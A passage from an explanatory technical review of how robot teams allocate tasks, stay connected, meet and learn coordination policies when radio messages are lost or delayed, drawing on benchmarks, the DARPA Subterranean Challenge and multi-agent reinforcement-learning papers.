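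In a separate static test, the robots stayed in place and exchanged messages for up to 500 rounds. After each round, a program outside the team combined their individual routes. The allocation counted as complete if every target appeared exactly once, and as stable if it then stayed the same through several checks and ten more rounds. Lott and Honary left CBAA out of this test because it assigns only one target at a time.

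| Algorithm | Complete at 50% loss, of 100 | Stable at 50% loss, of 100 | Longest route online, in steps | Total travel online, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPC | 100 | 100 | 25.12 | 66.95 |
| DMCHBA | 100 | 100 | 24.78 | 89.99 |
| ACBBA | 35 | 9 | 26.91 | 95.73 |
| DGA | 5 | 4 | 24.49 | 67.22 |
| PI | 18 | 3 | 29.05 | 105.92 |
| CBAA | – | – | 26.02 | 96.42 |

The first two columns of results come from the static test with independent loss, and the last two are averages over the 24 imperfect conditions while the robots were moving. DGA almost never produced a stable allocation in the static test, but when the robots were moving, its longest route was shorter on average than any other method's, and it led in 18 of the 24 conditions.

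The two results are compatible because only the static test requires full agreement. A static trial fails if even one target is missing or repeated. DGA is especially vulnerable to message loss because its robots send complete team plans in fragments and can use a plan only when every fragment has arrived. If a plan took four fragments, each sent once, only one plan in 16 would arrive complete, on average, if half the messages were lost.

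During a mission, a robot mainly needs a good next target. DGA's robots send only the routes that have changed, visit up to three targets from the best plan they hold, and then search for a new plan from wherever they are. When their plans differ, two robots sometimes visit the same target. With settings chosen to keep the longest route short, DGA averaged 1.35 repeat visits per mission, about the same as HIPC and fewer than DMCHBA's 1.71. The repeats add some steps, but DGA's routes are good enough to make up for them. As independent message loss rose from zero to 40%, its longest route grew by only 11%, from 21.9 to 24.4 steps.

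DMCHBA's perfect score in the static test is weak evidence that it tolerates message loss. Every robot began with the coordinates of all ten targets and all four robots, and no robot moved. DMCHBA always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so the robots agreed from the start. They sent no allocation messages, the only kind affected by the simulated loss, so DMCHBA would presumably have scored 100 out of 100 with the radios switched off. In the online test, where the robots had to learn each other's positions over the lossy link, DMCHBA's longest route grew by about 13% as independent loss rose to 40%.

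HIPC does exchange claims, but it benefited from the same shared start because its predictions were already right. Its stability is also weak evidence that its plans were good. In the static test with perfect delivery, the median longest route was 40 steps for HIPC, against 21 for DGA and 22.5 for DMCHBA, because HIPC's robots had agreed on plans that gave a lot of the work to a few of them. Instability also had causes other than message loss, since PI produced a stable allocation in only 70 of 100 trials when every message arrived.

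### Shorter plans on worse links

When robots divide work by auction, a robot that bids for more jobs ahead makes more commitments that can go out of date. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026) measured this with the ACBBA, PI and HIPC algorithms on 300 layouts of ten targets. When every message arrived, raising ACBBA's bundle limit (the number of jobs a robot can line up ahead) from 1 to 12 cut the team's total travel from 81 steps to 66. It also lengthened the longest route from 23 steps to 34, because fewer robots did more of the work.

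When each message had an independent 25% chance of being lost, the best of the tested bundle limits for total travel fell from 12 jobs to 2 for both ACBBA and PI. With the limit kept at 12, the ACBBA team traveled 14% farther than with a limit of 2, and its longest route was 30% longer. For the PI team, the increases were 7% and 42%. HIPC continued to do well with long bundles. Lott and Honary suggest that lost messages leave more outdated claims in long bundles, and that HIPC suffers less because each robot reconstructs part of the plan for itself, but they did not test that explanation directly. Whatever the cause, someone who tunes an auction on a good network may choose a setting that increases both total travel and the longest route once the network degrades.

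The benchmark results favour DGA and DMCHBA for missions that must finish early, and HIPC and DGA for teams that must save energy. However, DGA's lead over DMCHBA on the longest route is only 0.29 steps, or about half a second of driving, and Lott and Honary did not count computing time in the simulated missions. On their laptop, with every message delivered, DGA used 9.6 seconds of processor time per ten-target mission and DMCHBA used 0.025. Divided among four robots, DGA's computing time is 2.4 seconds each, which would more than erase its lead if the robots had to stop while they computed.

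### How far the rankings carry over

Two earlier benchmarks used the same kind of mission and reached different rankings. Lott and Honary recount that Nayak and colleagues (2020) compared five algorithms under the same three models of message loss, with 50 trials per condition. ACBBA was generally best at keeping the longest robot route short, while PI or HIPC looked better when the number of messages mattered more. That comparison did not include DGA or DMCHBA. Cao and colleagues (2025) included DGA and tested packet loss, bit errors and delay. They found that DGA gave the best conflict-free routes, while CBBA and HIPC often reached agreement with less communication and computation. The later results extend the 2020 findings more than they overturn them, since ACBBA lost its lead largely to algorithms that Nayak and colleagues had not tested.

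All of these rankings apply to missions in which the robots know the targets from the start. In the 2026 benchmark, the targets also stayed still, the grid had no obstacles, and the main experiment used four identical robots. A searcher in the valley has none of these advantages, because the walker's position is unknown and a ridge can block both the route and the radio. None of the six algorithms was a learned policy, so the benchmark gives no evidence on whether a learned policy would do better.

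The messages that prevented collisions were also exempt from loss. Under jamming, real robots would have to slow down, keep farther apart or rely on their sensors to avoid each other, and the step counts don't include any extra steps this would take.

### Robot soccer with very few messages

In robot soccer, the jobs change during play. In one league of RoboCup, an international robotics competition, teams of identical humanoid robots play without human control, and the organisers have deliberately restricted their communication. Each robot could once send five packets a second. By 2023, a whole team was limited to 1,200 packets per match, each of at most 128 bytes. For seven robots playing for 20 minutes, that averages one packet per robot every seven seconds.

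Suriani, Affinita and colleagues (2025), in *Multi Robot Coordination in Highly Dynamic Environments*, developed a method for this league in which every robot simulates the auction by itself. Each robot estimates the state of the field and what each teammate has observed. It corrects the estimate when a packet arrives and otherwise predicts forward, for example by projecting the ball's motion from its last measured speed. The robot then scores how well each teammate would perform each role and fills the roles in order of importance. Robots send packets only when something significant happens, such as finding the ball after the whole team has lost sight of it.

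The method reduced the time several robots spent trying to play striker at once by 52%. Suriani and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to sending messages when events occur instead of at fixed intervals. A better model of where opponents were likely to move also helped. Most of the data came from a simulator, and the team assessed the method only qualitatively at the 2023 competition, so the 52% does not measure performance in real matches.

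Like DMCHBA, the method assumes that all robots will reach the same assignment because their estimates of the world are nearly the same, but the remaining overlaps show that this is not always true. On a soccer pitch, a robot with a wrong prediction can often see a teammate already at the ball and correct its estimate. But two drones on opposite sides of a ridge can't see each other, and their estimates can drift further apart while they are out of contact.

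## How do robot teams restore contact or work without it?

The surest way to stop two drones' estimates from drifting apart is to keep the drones where the ridge won't block their radio link. If that restricts the search too much, the team can relay data through other robots, send a robot back to deliver the data, arrange to meet, or coordinate without radio.

### Staying connected

To keep a team connected, designers need to know which links it can do without. They describe the team as a communication graph, with a point for each robot and a line between any two robots that can exchange messages directly. The team is connected if every robot can exchange messages with every other, either directly or through teammates.

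Suppose drones A, B and C can all reach one another, while D can reach only C. If the link between A and B fails, they can still exchange messages through C, but if the link between C and D fails, D loses contact with the whole team. Losing drone C would also isolate D, so C is a cut-vertex, a robot whose loss splits the rest of the team into groups that can't communicate with each other.

Algebraic connectivity measures how close a team is to splitting. It is calculated from a matrix called the Laplacian, which has each robot's number of links on the diagonal and, elsewhere, −1 for each pair with a link and 0 for each pair without one.

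| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The algebraic connectivity is this matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue. Each drone can be assigned a number so that the four numbers add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1. Squaring the difference between each pair of linked drones' numbers and adding the results gives a total, and the algebraic connectivity is the smallest total possible. If no link joins D to the others, A, B and C can share one number while D has another, which makes the total zero. In a connected team, the total is always more than zero.

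| Links | Eigenvalues | Algebraic connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Without A–B | 0, 1, 1, 4 | 1 |
| Without C–D | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0 (split) |
| As above, plus A–D | 0, 2, 4, 4 | 2 |

With the extra link, losing any one link or drone cannot split the team. A controller can therefore keep a team together by ruling out any movement that would lower the algebraic connectivity below a chosen minimum. But no robot can observe the whole graph directly, so under decentralised control each robot has to estimate the algebraic connectivity from its teammates' messages, and the estimate becomes less accurate as the links degrade.

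The larger drawback is restricted movement. At the Mars Yard robots' typical range of about 40 metres, a chain of six could reach at most 240 metres from the ground station, and five of them would mainly relay messages from the sixth.

A team can limit this drawback by forming a chain only when an operator needs one, for example to watch live video or steer a robot through a door. *MoRoCo* tested this in a simulated office with two operators and eight robots. Forming a chain took about 38 seconds on average, and the robots outside it kept exploring.

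### Relays in the Subterranean Challenge

Between 2019 and 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the Subterranean Challenge, in which teams of robots searched tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves for hidden objects. According to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), an operator at the base station had to report each object's type and its position to within 5 metres. A robot's find therefore scored no points if the data didn't reach the operator.

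*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes the winning team's mesh network, in which each node passes on messages for the others. Military radios also commonly use this design. The base station, the walking robots and a wheeled rover all acted as nodes, while the flying robots used the network but did not extend it. Some of the walking robots also carried small relays called breadcrumbs, which they dropped when the human supervisor told them to. The supervisor had to plan ahead, because a robot that had lost contact couldn't receive the order to drop a relay.

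*System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) compares the three kinds of radio that another team carried. Wi-Fi provided 50 megabits per second at short range, a second radio provided 1 megabit per second at medium range, and a third had the longest range but provided only 432 bits per second. Sending a 10-megabyte map at that rate would take more than two days, but the operator could use the link to call a robot back into range of the faster radios.

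Team CSIRO Data61, led by Australia's national science agency, originally planned to send data back along a long chain of dropped relays. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) reports that the team's robots dropped only a few relays in the Urban Circuit, the second preliminary round. The team's analysis showed that most of the data had passed through the robots' own radios or arrived when they returned to base. The team then gave the robots enough autonomy to work out of contact and return once they had gathered enough to report.

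In the 2021 final, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 both scored 23 points, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. The result shows that a team whose robots often worked out of contact could match one built around a mesh. It doesn't isolate the effect of communications, because the teams also had different robots and software, and CSIRO Data61 still used some relays.

Carrying data back can be faster than sending it. Suppose a drone has 10 gigabytes of photographs and is 2 kilometres from the operator. Flying back at 10 metres per second takes 200 seconds, equivalent to sending the photographs over a link of 400 megabits per second. A steady link of 10 megabits per second would take more than two hours to send them. But the link would deliver the first photograph within seconds, and the drone could keep searching while it transmitted.

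### Meeting at planned times

A robot that returns to base on its own initiative may travel farther than it needs to. Several planners published since the Challenge let robots meet partway, at times and places they agree on in advance.

In *CoCoPlan*, where the whole team meets at once, one robot collects the tasks that the others have discovered and looks for the plan that will complete the most tasks per second before the next meeting. Finishing 6 tasks in 40 seconds, for instance, is better than finishing 9 in 75. The planner first places everyone's meeting position where the last robot will finish its work. It then moves each of the other robots' positions closer to that robot's own work, keeping it in radio range of a robot already placed. The robots can then meet as a spread-out network and travel less.

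In simulations with ten robots, *CoCoPlan* completed 99.0 tasks in one underground environment and 98.7 in another. RING, in which robots meet fixed partners in pairs and pass information along a chain, completed 52.3 and 49.0. Its robots typically had a gap of 85 to 106 seconds between finishing their last task and the next meeting, compared with less than 3 seconds for *CoCoPlan*. But a simpler rule, in which the team replanned whenever ten tasks had accumulated, completed 95.3 and 95.7. *CoCoPlan*'s lead over that rule is small, given only three trials in each environment. Most of the gain over RING seems to come from bringing the whole team together, and much less from optimising the timing.

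*MoRoCo* uses pairwise meetings and limits how old the operator's information can get. The robots form a ring, and each meets its two neighbours in turn. At a meeting, the two robots merge their maps, divide the unexplored places between them and agree when to meet next. They also check whether one of them must go to the operator. If the limit is 160 seconds and the operator is sure to receive everything collected up to second 300, a robot must bring newer data by second 460. If the pair can postpone the trip and still meet that deadline, both continue exploring. Otherwise, the one that can reach the operator sooner goes.

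With one operator and four robots, *MoRoCo* fully explored three simulated environments under the 160-second limit. The best of three earlier methods explored 51%, 72% and 20% of them, although the researchers had to add return trips to methods not designed for such a limit. Much of the improvement came from the operator's interaction with the team. When the researchers switched this off, *MoRoCo* explored only 76%, 81% and 33%. The robots' top speed was 1 metre per second, so they could carry data at most 160 metres within the limit, and could not cover distant areas if the operator stayed in one place.

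*SLEI3D* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sends a mobile ground station to collect the data. Explorer drones map buildings, and inspector drones photograph details such as cracks. Each explorer predicts when work on its building will be finished by multiplying the time spent so far by two ratios, total volume to explored volume and features found to features inspected. If an explorer has mapped a quarter of a building in 60 seconds, and the inspectors have covered 8 of the 12 features found, it predicts 60 × 4 × 1.5 = 360 seconds. The station then plans to meet the explorer at a corner of the building at that time.

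In a simulated city, the mission took an average of 1,699 seconds with the new method, 2,462 when the station stayed still and explorers returned at fixed intervals, and 2,659 with CARIC, an earlier method that sets meeting points in advance. In a smaller scene, the averages were 744, 940 and 1,009 seconds. However, the new method's three runs there ranged from 573 to 976 seconds, so its advantage over the stationary station is uncertain.

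None of these three papers compares its planner with a team that stays connected throughout, so they show gains only over other ways of meeting. The physical tests were also small, with four to seven robots. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the robots had a working network, and a central computer imposed the limits on range and line of sight.

### When a robot misses a meeting

A robot waiting at a meeting point can't tell whether its teammate is late or has crashed. If it leaves too soon, it may abandon a working teammate, but waiting uses up mission time. The three planners handle this tradeoff differently.

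| Planner | Who is waiting | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| *CoCoPlan* | The rest of the team | Everyone waits until the missing robot arrives |
| *MoRoCo* | A neighbour in the ring | It waits 30 or 60 seconds, depending on its place in the ring, then drops the missing robot |
| Chen and colleagues | The ground station | It leaves after 10 seconds and treats the explorer as failed |
| Chen and colleagues | An explorer, for the station | It waits until the station arrives |
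| Chen and colleagues | An explorer, for an inspector | It carries on after 10 seconds and tries one more meeting |

Under the first rule, one crashed robot could hold up the whole team indefinitely, since *CoCoPlan* describes no time limit.

In *MoRoCo*, two of ten robots failed during one simulation. Their neighbours detected the failures after waiting the set times, closed the gaps in the rings and finished exploring. The planner also lets robots leave the ring on purpose, for instance to join a relay chain, and rejoin by going to the operator and waiting for a teammate. A late robot could presumably rejoin the same way.

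The rules for the mobile station are riskier because the station and the explorers follow different ones. An explorer that arrives 15 seconds late will find the station gone and must wait for it, even though the station has dropped that explorer from its schedule. The explorer regains contact only if the two happen to meet or a backup radio network reaches it. Chen and colleagues propose such a network for short interruptions.

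When robots carry data, a crash can also destroy work the team has already done. In one simulation, an explorer failed 338 seconds into the mission, before it could hand over its results for a building. Another group had to start that building again, and the mission took 1,215 seconds instead of 788. This is a 54% increase, which Chen and colleagues describe as slightly longer. More frequent meetings would put less data at risk but leave less time for the work.

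### Coordinating without radio

Robots can also influence each other without sending messages. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* distinguishes direct communication from physical contact and from stigmergy, which is indirect communication through changes to the surroundings. Ants use stigmergy when they lay scent trails that other ants follow.

Physical contact could help the two drones that carry a medical pack on ropes. When one starts to lift, the load on the other changes, and the second drone can respond even if every radio message is lost. Stigmergy works between robots that are never in the same place at the same time. A ground robot could leave a marker at the entrance to a tunnel it has searched, and a teammate could read it an hour later. But if the walker entered the tunnel in the meantime, the marker would still be there and would be out of date. Scent trails evaporate, which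 has the advantage of gradually removing old information.

Flocking depends on robots sensing their neighbours. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds animated flocks of simulated birds with three rules: avoid crowding your neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. The birds needed no leader or group plan. A robot can follow the same rules if it knows where its neighbours are and how they are moving, which it can learn from a camera or radio.

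A camera's estimate of a neighbour's distance becomes less accurate as the neighbour gets farther away. In a camera that spreads 1,000 pixels over 90 degrees, a drone half a metre wide spans about 32 pixels at 10 metres but only 8 at 40 metres. A one-pixel error therefore shifts the estimated distance by about 0.3 metres when the drone is 10 metres away and 5 metres when it is 40 metres away. Jamming doesn't affect the camera, but darkness, smoke or a ridge can hide the neighbour completely.

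### When neighbour positions stop arriving

Many swarms use flocking-style rules but still get their neighbours' positions by radio. *Simulating the Effect of Degraded Wireless Communications on Emergent Behavior* (Fraser, Hunjet and Szabo, 2017) tested what happens when those positions arrive late or not at all. Its 25 simulated robots started close together and had to spread out into a connected network. Each robot broadcast its position. It moved away from its nearest neighbour if they were less than 60 metres apart, moved closer if more than 70 metres apart, and otherwise stayed where it was.

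With perfect communication, the robots formed a regular grid. The researchers then made each robot send other data over the same radio channel, which delayed or blocked the position messages. A robot discarded any position more than two seconds old. If it had none left, it stood still.

In the worst case, each robot sent 50 kilobytes of other data per second and updated its position once a second. Together, the 25 robots tried to send about 10 megabits per second over a channel that could carry only 1. At times no robot moved, and after ten minutes the swarm covered 15% less ground than with perfect communication. Standing still prolonged the congestion, because robots that stayed bunched together kept competing for the same channel. Performance improved slightly once they spread out.

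Moderate congestion mainly slowed the robots down. With 10 kilobytes of other data per second, robots that sent their positions once a second eventually covered about as much ground as those that sent them ten times a second, but they took much longer. Fraser and colleagues recommend giving position messages priority over other traffic. They also found a warning sign that a robot can compute by itself, which is the correlation between whether it is moving in one second and whether it is moving in the next. This correlation was 0.97 on a good network and fell to 0.55 in the worst case, because the robots kept stopping and starting.

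The two-second limit suited these robots because they moved at 1 metre per second, so they were never more than 2 metres from their stored positions. A drone flying at 15 metres per second could be 30 metres away, half the minimum spacing. A shorter limit would make the stored positions more accurate but leave the robots standing still more often. Fraser and colleagues did not vary the limit. Their robots could also pass through each other, so the simulation does not show how many collisions outdated positions would cause.

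### When a shorter range helps

Less communication is sometimes better, even when the radio works. In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) studied robot swarms that had to agree on the best option in an environment that could change. The swarms adapted better when the robots had a shorter communication range, both in mathematical models and simulations and in experiments with 50 small robots called Kilobots. The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* gives the example of a swarm monitoring a forest fire that suddenly changes direction.

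A shorter communication range can help robots that find a better site keep favouring it while most of the swarm still prefers the old one. Suppose 50 robots have agreed on a site, and then the five nearest to a new, better site discover it. In a simplified version of the decision rule, each robot sometimes copies the choice of a randomly selected robot within range. If one of the five can communicate with the whole swarm, 45 of the 49 robots it might copy favour the old site, so it has a 92% chance of copying the outdated choice each time. If only its four nearest neighbours are in range, and two of them have also found the new site, the chance is 50%. The new choice is then more likely to survive among nearby robots until others adopt it.

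This advantage depends on the environment changing. *Balancing Collective Exploration and Exploitation in Multi-Agent and Multi-Robot Systems*, a review, describes work on foraging swarms in which maximum sharing was best when nothing changed. *Information Exchange Design Patterns for Robot Swarm Foraging* identifies a similar trade-off, in which a longer communication range spreads useful information faster but can also send more robots to places no longer worth visiting.

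The pattern of links matters as well as their number. In *Adaptive Foraging in Dynamic Environments Using Scale-Free Interaction Networks*, Rausch, Simoens and Khaluf (2020) simulated swarms in which a few robots had very many links and most had few. These swarms responded to changes faster than swarms whose robots communicated only with those nearby, but their collective decisions were less coherent.

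Later work has mostly extended the 2021 finding. *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines* (2026) cites two follow-ups, a 2022 paper on the benefits of limited communication and slow sensing, and a 2024 paper on swarms whose robots differ. Andreagiovanni Reina, one of the original researchers, co-wrote both, so neither is an independent test. *Visual social information use in collective foraging* simulated foragers that watch each other and suggests that limited vision might make swarms more adaptive in a similar way. *Active Matter as a framework for living systems-inspired Robophysics* (2025) recommends that swarms limit what they send, when and to whom. Designers can write such limits by hand, as in robot soccer, or train a policy that learns them.

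The benefit of a short communication range doesn't mean that jamming would help a swarm. A short range removes only distant robots' messages, while jamming can also block those from nearby robots, which are more likely to have noticed a local change. The experiments also involved a swarm choosing one option together. A team dividing up jobs, or an operator waiting for a photograph of a red jacket, may need a message that a shorter range would cut off.

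## What do learned policies do when communication fails?

In the methods described so far, designers chose in advance what a robot should do when messages stop, such as hover, bid again or fly to a meeting point. A learned policy's response comes from training instead, and it may be useless if messages never stopped during training.

### How a team of robots learns

In reinforcement learning, a program controls a simulated robot, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts the robot's policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning does this for several robots at once. This is harder because each robot's teammates also keep changing their behaviour, so an action that led to high reward early in training may not do so later.

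Most researchers use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a second program, often called a critic, can use information from all the robots to estimate the team's expected reward. An action that turns out better than the critic's estimate has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely. After training, the robots don't need the critic, and each acts on its own observations and any messages it receives.

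The usual mathematical model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world has a state, such as the positions of all six drones and the walker. At each step, every robot receives an observation that reveals part of the state, and its policy turns that observation into an action. The state and the robots' actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and the team receives a shared reward r. The aim is to find the policies with the highest expected value of

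r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one.

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add a communication matrix to this model and call the result a hybrid POMDP. Each entry is the probability that one robot receives another's observation at a given step. If three drones normally receive 90% of each other's reports, but a jammer is operating close to drone A, the matrix might look like this:

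| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A receives | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B receives | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C receives | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

If the losses are independent, drone A has a 1% chance of hearing from both teammates in the same step. A team shares everything if its matrix is all ones, and nothing if every entry off the diagonal is zero. The robots don't know the matrix in advance, so Santos and colleagues score a policy by its average reward over the matrices that might occur. In most of their tests, every pair of robots has the same probability p.

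### Why perfect messages produce a fragile policy

In the earlier example of two drones on a track, the bridge is at 0 metres and the hut is at 800. Suppose drone A, at 500 metres, has trained with perfect messages and learned a sensible rule: take the bridge if the other drone is beyond 500 metres, and otherwise take the hut. Drone B is at 1,000 metres, but its message gets lost. A's policy still requires a number for B's position, so the software fills in zero. Zero is also the position of the bridge, so A acts as if B were there and flies to the hut, where B is also heading.

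This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a policy is trained in and those it is used in. The number for B's position was always correct during training, so A never lost reward by relying on it. In a real policy, the rule would be encoded in the many weights of a neural network, and nobody could find the problem by reading them.

In the tag game in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), a team trained with perfect messages scored 75.9 when all its messages arrived and 1.5 under the heaviest distance-dependent message loss. Under the same loss, teams trained with 20%, 50% or 80% of their messages dropped scored between 66 and 71. Scores varied widely, and the standard deviations for the teams trained with dropped messages were nearly as large as their averages.

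The experiment also included a team trained without messages. It scored 71.2 under the heaviest loss but only 5.2 when every message arrived. The paper treats this team's poor scores as evidence that the robots need to communicate. More likely, the messages disrupted this team because it had never trained with them. If so, messages helped little in this game, because even with every message, the team trained to use them scored only about five points more than this team did under the heaviest loss.

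### Training with bad links

The most direct remedy is message dropout, which Kim, Cho and Sung proposed in 2019. It randomly discards messages during training, so the policy also learns from situations where some are missing. On the track, drone A's input for B's position would sometimes be zero when B was nowhere near the bridge, so A would learn to rely on that input less. A still couldn't tell a missing position from a true zero. Designers can fix this by adding a flag, an extra input that is 1 if the message arrived and 0 if it didn't.

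Santos and colleagues tested dropout with and without flags. In a task where each of two robots saw positions along only one axis, flags improved one learning algorithm's average score from −181 to −164 (scores closer to zero are better). In the four-robot version, flags did not improve that algorithm's score.

Dropout can also prevent a team from learning at all. In a foraging task, with two of the four learning algorithms, robots trained with dropout scored 0.03 or less, while robots that used only their own observations scored 0.31 and 0.36. A policy that seldom receives messages during training may have too little chance to learn to use them.

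Learned policies do better when the message losses in training resemble those in use. In the 2025 work on communication-constrained priors, a "prior" is a model of which messages the link is likely to lose. On a task in which robots spread out to cover landmarks, teams trained with a generic 20% dropout scored −127.6 under medium distance-dependent loss. Teams trained with that same kind of loss did better, scoring −98.0. But engineers can match the training to the link only if they know what the link will be like, and they may not know this when an opponent is disrupting it.

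The paper's own method also changes the reward. It adds a bonus when messages that arrive intact influence the robots' actions, and subtracts a penalty when lossy ones do. In the tag game, this raised the score to between 131 and 138 in every condition. The score was as high under the heaviest loss as with perfect links, so better use of messages during the test is unlikely to explain the gain. The reward changes may instead have helped the team learn to play tag better.

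### Filling in what is missing

Many learned policies have a memory. A recurrent neural network carries a summary of earlier inputs from one step to the next, so a robot can still use what it heard from a teammate two seconds ago. All the policies that Santos and colleagues compared had such a memory, so their results do not show how much memory helps by itself.

A remembered position becomes wrong as the teammate moves. The soccer robots dealt with this by projecting the ball's motion forward with a formula. Santos and colleagues' system, MARO, learns to do the projecting. During training, a neural network receives all the robots' observations and predicts how each one will change by the next step. Its loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

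L = −Σᵢ log p(Δᵢ | o, h)

where Δᵢ is the actual change in robot i's observation, o is the set of current observations and h is a memory of earlier ones. The network predicts a normal distribution for each change, with a mean m and a spread s. For a single number, the loss is then (Δ − m)²/2s² + log s, plus a constant. If the prediction is 2 metres out, a spread of 1 metre gives a loss of 2.0, a spread of 2 metres gives 1.2 and a spread of 10 metres gives 2.3. The network therefore does best if its spread matches its typical error.

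In use, each robot runs its own copy of the predictor. If a teammate's observation arrives, the robot uses it. Otherwise, the robot adds the predicted change to its last estimate and passes the result to the policy. During a long outage, each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors can accumulate.

Santos and colleagues tested MARO on six small simulated tasks with four learning algorithms each, and report that it matched or beat the alternatives in 22 of the 24 combinations. It lost most clearly in the foraging task, where it scored 0.35 and 0.44 with two of the algorithms, while message dropout scored 0.53 and 0.59. MARO's policies had trained with perfect messages and had never had to act almost entirely on predictions. When the researchers dropped messages during training and let the predictor fill the gaps, the scores rose to 0.52 and 0.60. This change made MARO worse in some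 other combinations, so they recommend deciding case by case whether to use it.

Two features of these tests made the benefits of prediction easier to demonstrate. Every robot received all the observations at the first step, even in the runs with no communication. The researchers also left out some standard benchmark tasks after finding that sharing observations did not help there, even over perfect links. That was reasonable for a study of communication, but the results therefore come from tasks selected, and in several cases designed, to make communication matter.

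### Predicting what matters most

MARO's loss function treats every training step as equally important. Robots in training try many random actions and abandon many habits, and a predictor that learns all of this wastes effort on behaviour it will never have to predict. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, therefore weight each step by its advantage A:

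raw weight = max(0, 1 + λA)

w = raw weight ÷ average raw weight in the batch

L = average of w × (−log p(Δ | o))

λ is 1 throughout. If three steps have advantages of +1, 0 and −1.5, their raw weights are 2, 1 and 0. The average is 1, so the final weights are the same. The first step counts twice as much as the second, and the third step, which went badly, doesn't count.

Kafadar and colleagues justify the weights by working out how the predictor's loss will change after the policy's next update. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more common, so the predictor will soon encounter them more often. The argument is approximate because it replaces a term that varies between steps with the constant λ. The weighting may also make the predictor worse at predicting a teammate in trouble, since it ignores steps that went badly. The five test tasks don't check this because none includes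 a failing robot.

In each cell below, the first score is for ordinary MARO and the second is for the value-aware version. Both used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and trained with perfect communication.

| Task | What the robots must share | No messages | 20% arrive | All arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | One robot knows where the target is, the other where both robots are | −102.6, −37.5 | −35.9, −26.3 | −24.4, −24.3 |
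| SpreadXY-2 | Each of two robots sees positions along one axis | −213.8, −188.9 | −171.4, −163.5 | −153.8, −153.8 |
| SpreadXY-4 | The same, with two teams of two | −1,264.4, −1,133.6 | −981.7, −937.0 | −834.4, −834.4 |
| SpreadBlindfold | Each of three robots knows only its own position and speed, and the landmarks | −422.0, −424.6 | −421.5, −423.5 | −423.4, −423.4 |
| SpeakerListener | A stationary robot sees the target that a moving one must reach | −27.0, −27.4 | −26.6, −29.0 | −27.2, −27.2 |

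Kafadar and colleagues report that under severe message loss, returns rose by more than 20% on average and variance fell by 64.7%. Both figures match the averages of six comparisons, which cover the first three tasks, each with no messages arriving and with 20% arriving. Returns on HearSee without messages rose by 63%, which accounts for much of the first figure, while returns in the other five comparisons rose by 12% on average. The 64.7% is the average fall in the standard deviation. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, fell by about 80%.

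The new weighting brought no gain in SpreadBlindfold or SpeakerListener, where its average scores were slightly worse when messages were lost. Ordinary MARO did about as well in these tasks without messages as with all of them, so there was no drop in performance for the weighting to reduce. This is odd for SpreadBlindfold, which Santos and colleagues had designed to make sharing matter. The two predictors also trained on batches of different sizes, 10 steps for the value-aware version and 32 for ordinary MARO, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference.

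### Telling the policy which inputs are guesses

When communication fails, the value-aware system gives the policy a predicted observation in the same form as a real one. Kafadar and colleagues write that the robot continues "without explicit awareness of the underlying communication failure". The predictor also estimates its own uncertainty, but the policy doesn't receive that estimate.

Suppose a drone flying north at 10 metres per second goes silent behind the ridge. A predictor trained on drones flying search routes may keep moving its estimated position north. If the drone has instead turned south for home under its lost-link procedure, it will be 600 metres from its predicted position after 30 seconds. A policy without flags would rely on that position as much as on a fresh report.

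Other designs give the software some sign of what information is missing. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026) divide warehouse robots into groups and give each group a predictor for messages from the other groups. The predictor receives a flag for each missing message. During training, its errors count only when the message was missing, so it is trained on the cases in which the robots will need it.

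A safety filter then checks the proposed moves. It lists every position that each robot in the neighbouring groups could reach in the next step and looks for the smallest change to the group's own moves that avoids a conflict. If it finds none, the robots carry out a preset fallback. When messages are missing, the filter starts from predicted positions, so if a prediction is badly wrong, it may check the wrong part of the floor for conflicts. In simulation, Sun and colleagues found that the method completed more tasks under communication loss, but they assumed perfect communication within each group.

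In *EgoSwarm* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), robots learned from more than 50 hours of recordings of people working together, as well as from robot demonstrations. Each robot's policy receives the age of a teammate's message, the quality of the link and flags for missing parts. It gives a message less weight as the message gets older or less certain, or as the link gets worse. The age-dependent part of the weight is e^(−λt), where t is the message's age. If λ were 0.5 per second, a message two seconds old would have 37% of the weight of a new one.

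The researchers also simulated delayed, lost and incomplete messages during training. On real robots, the policy's success rate averaged 72.2% across household, industrial and wiring tasks, but this average alone does not show how well the policy copes when messages are lost.

### Learning when to send, and when to wait

A policy can also learn to put less load on the network. In *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network*, Agarwal, Asija and colleagues (2025) trained a policy called QNet for devices that track moving vehicles by querying a server. Every tenth of a second, each device decides whether to send a query. The devices' information gets old if they query too rarely, but also if they all query constantly and congest the network.

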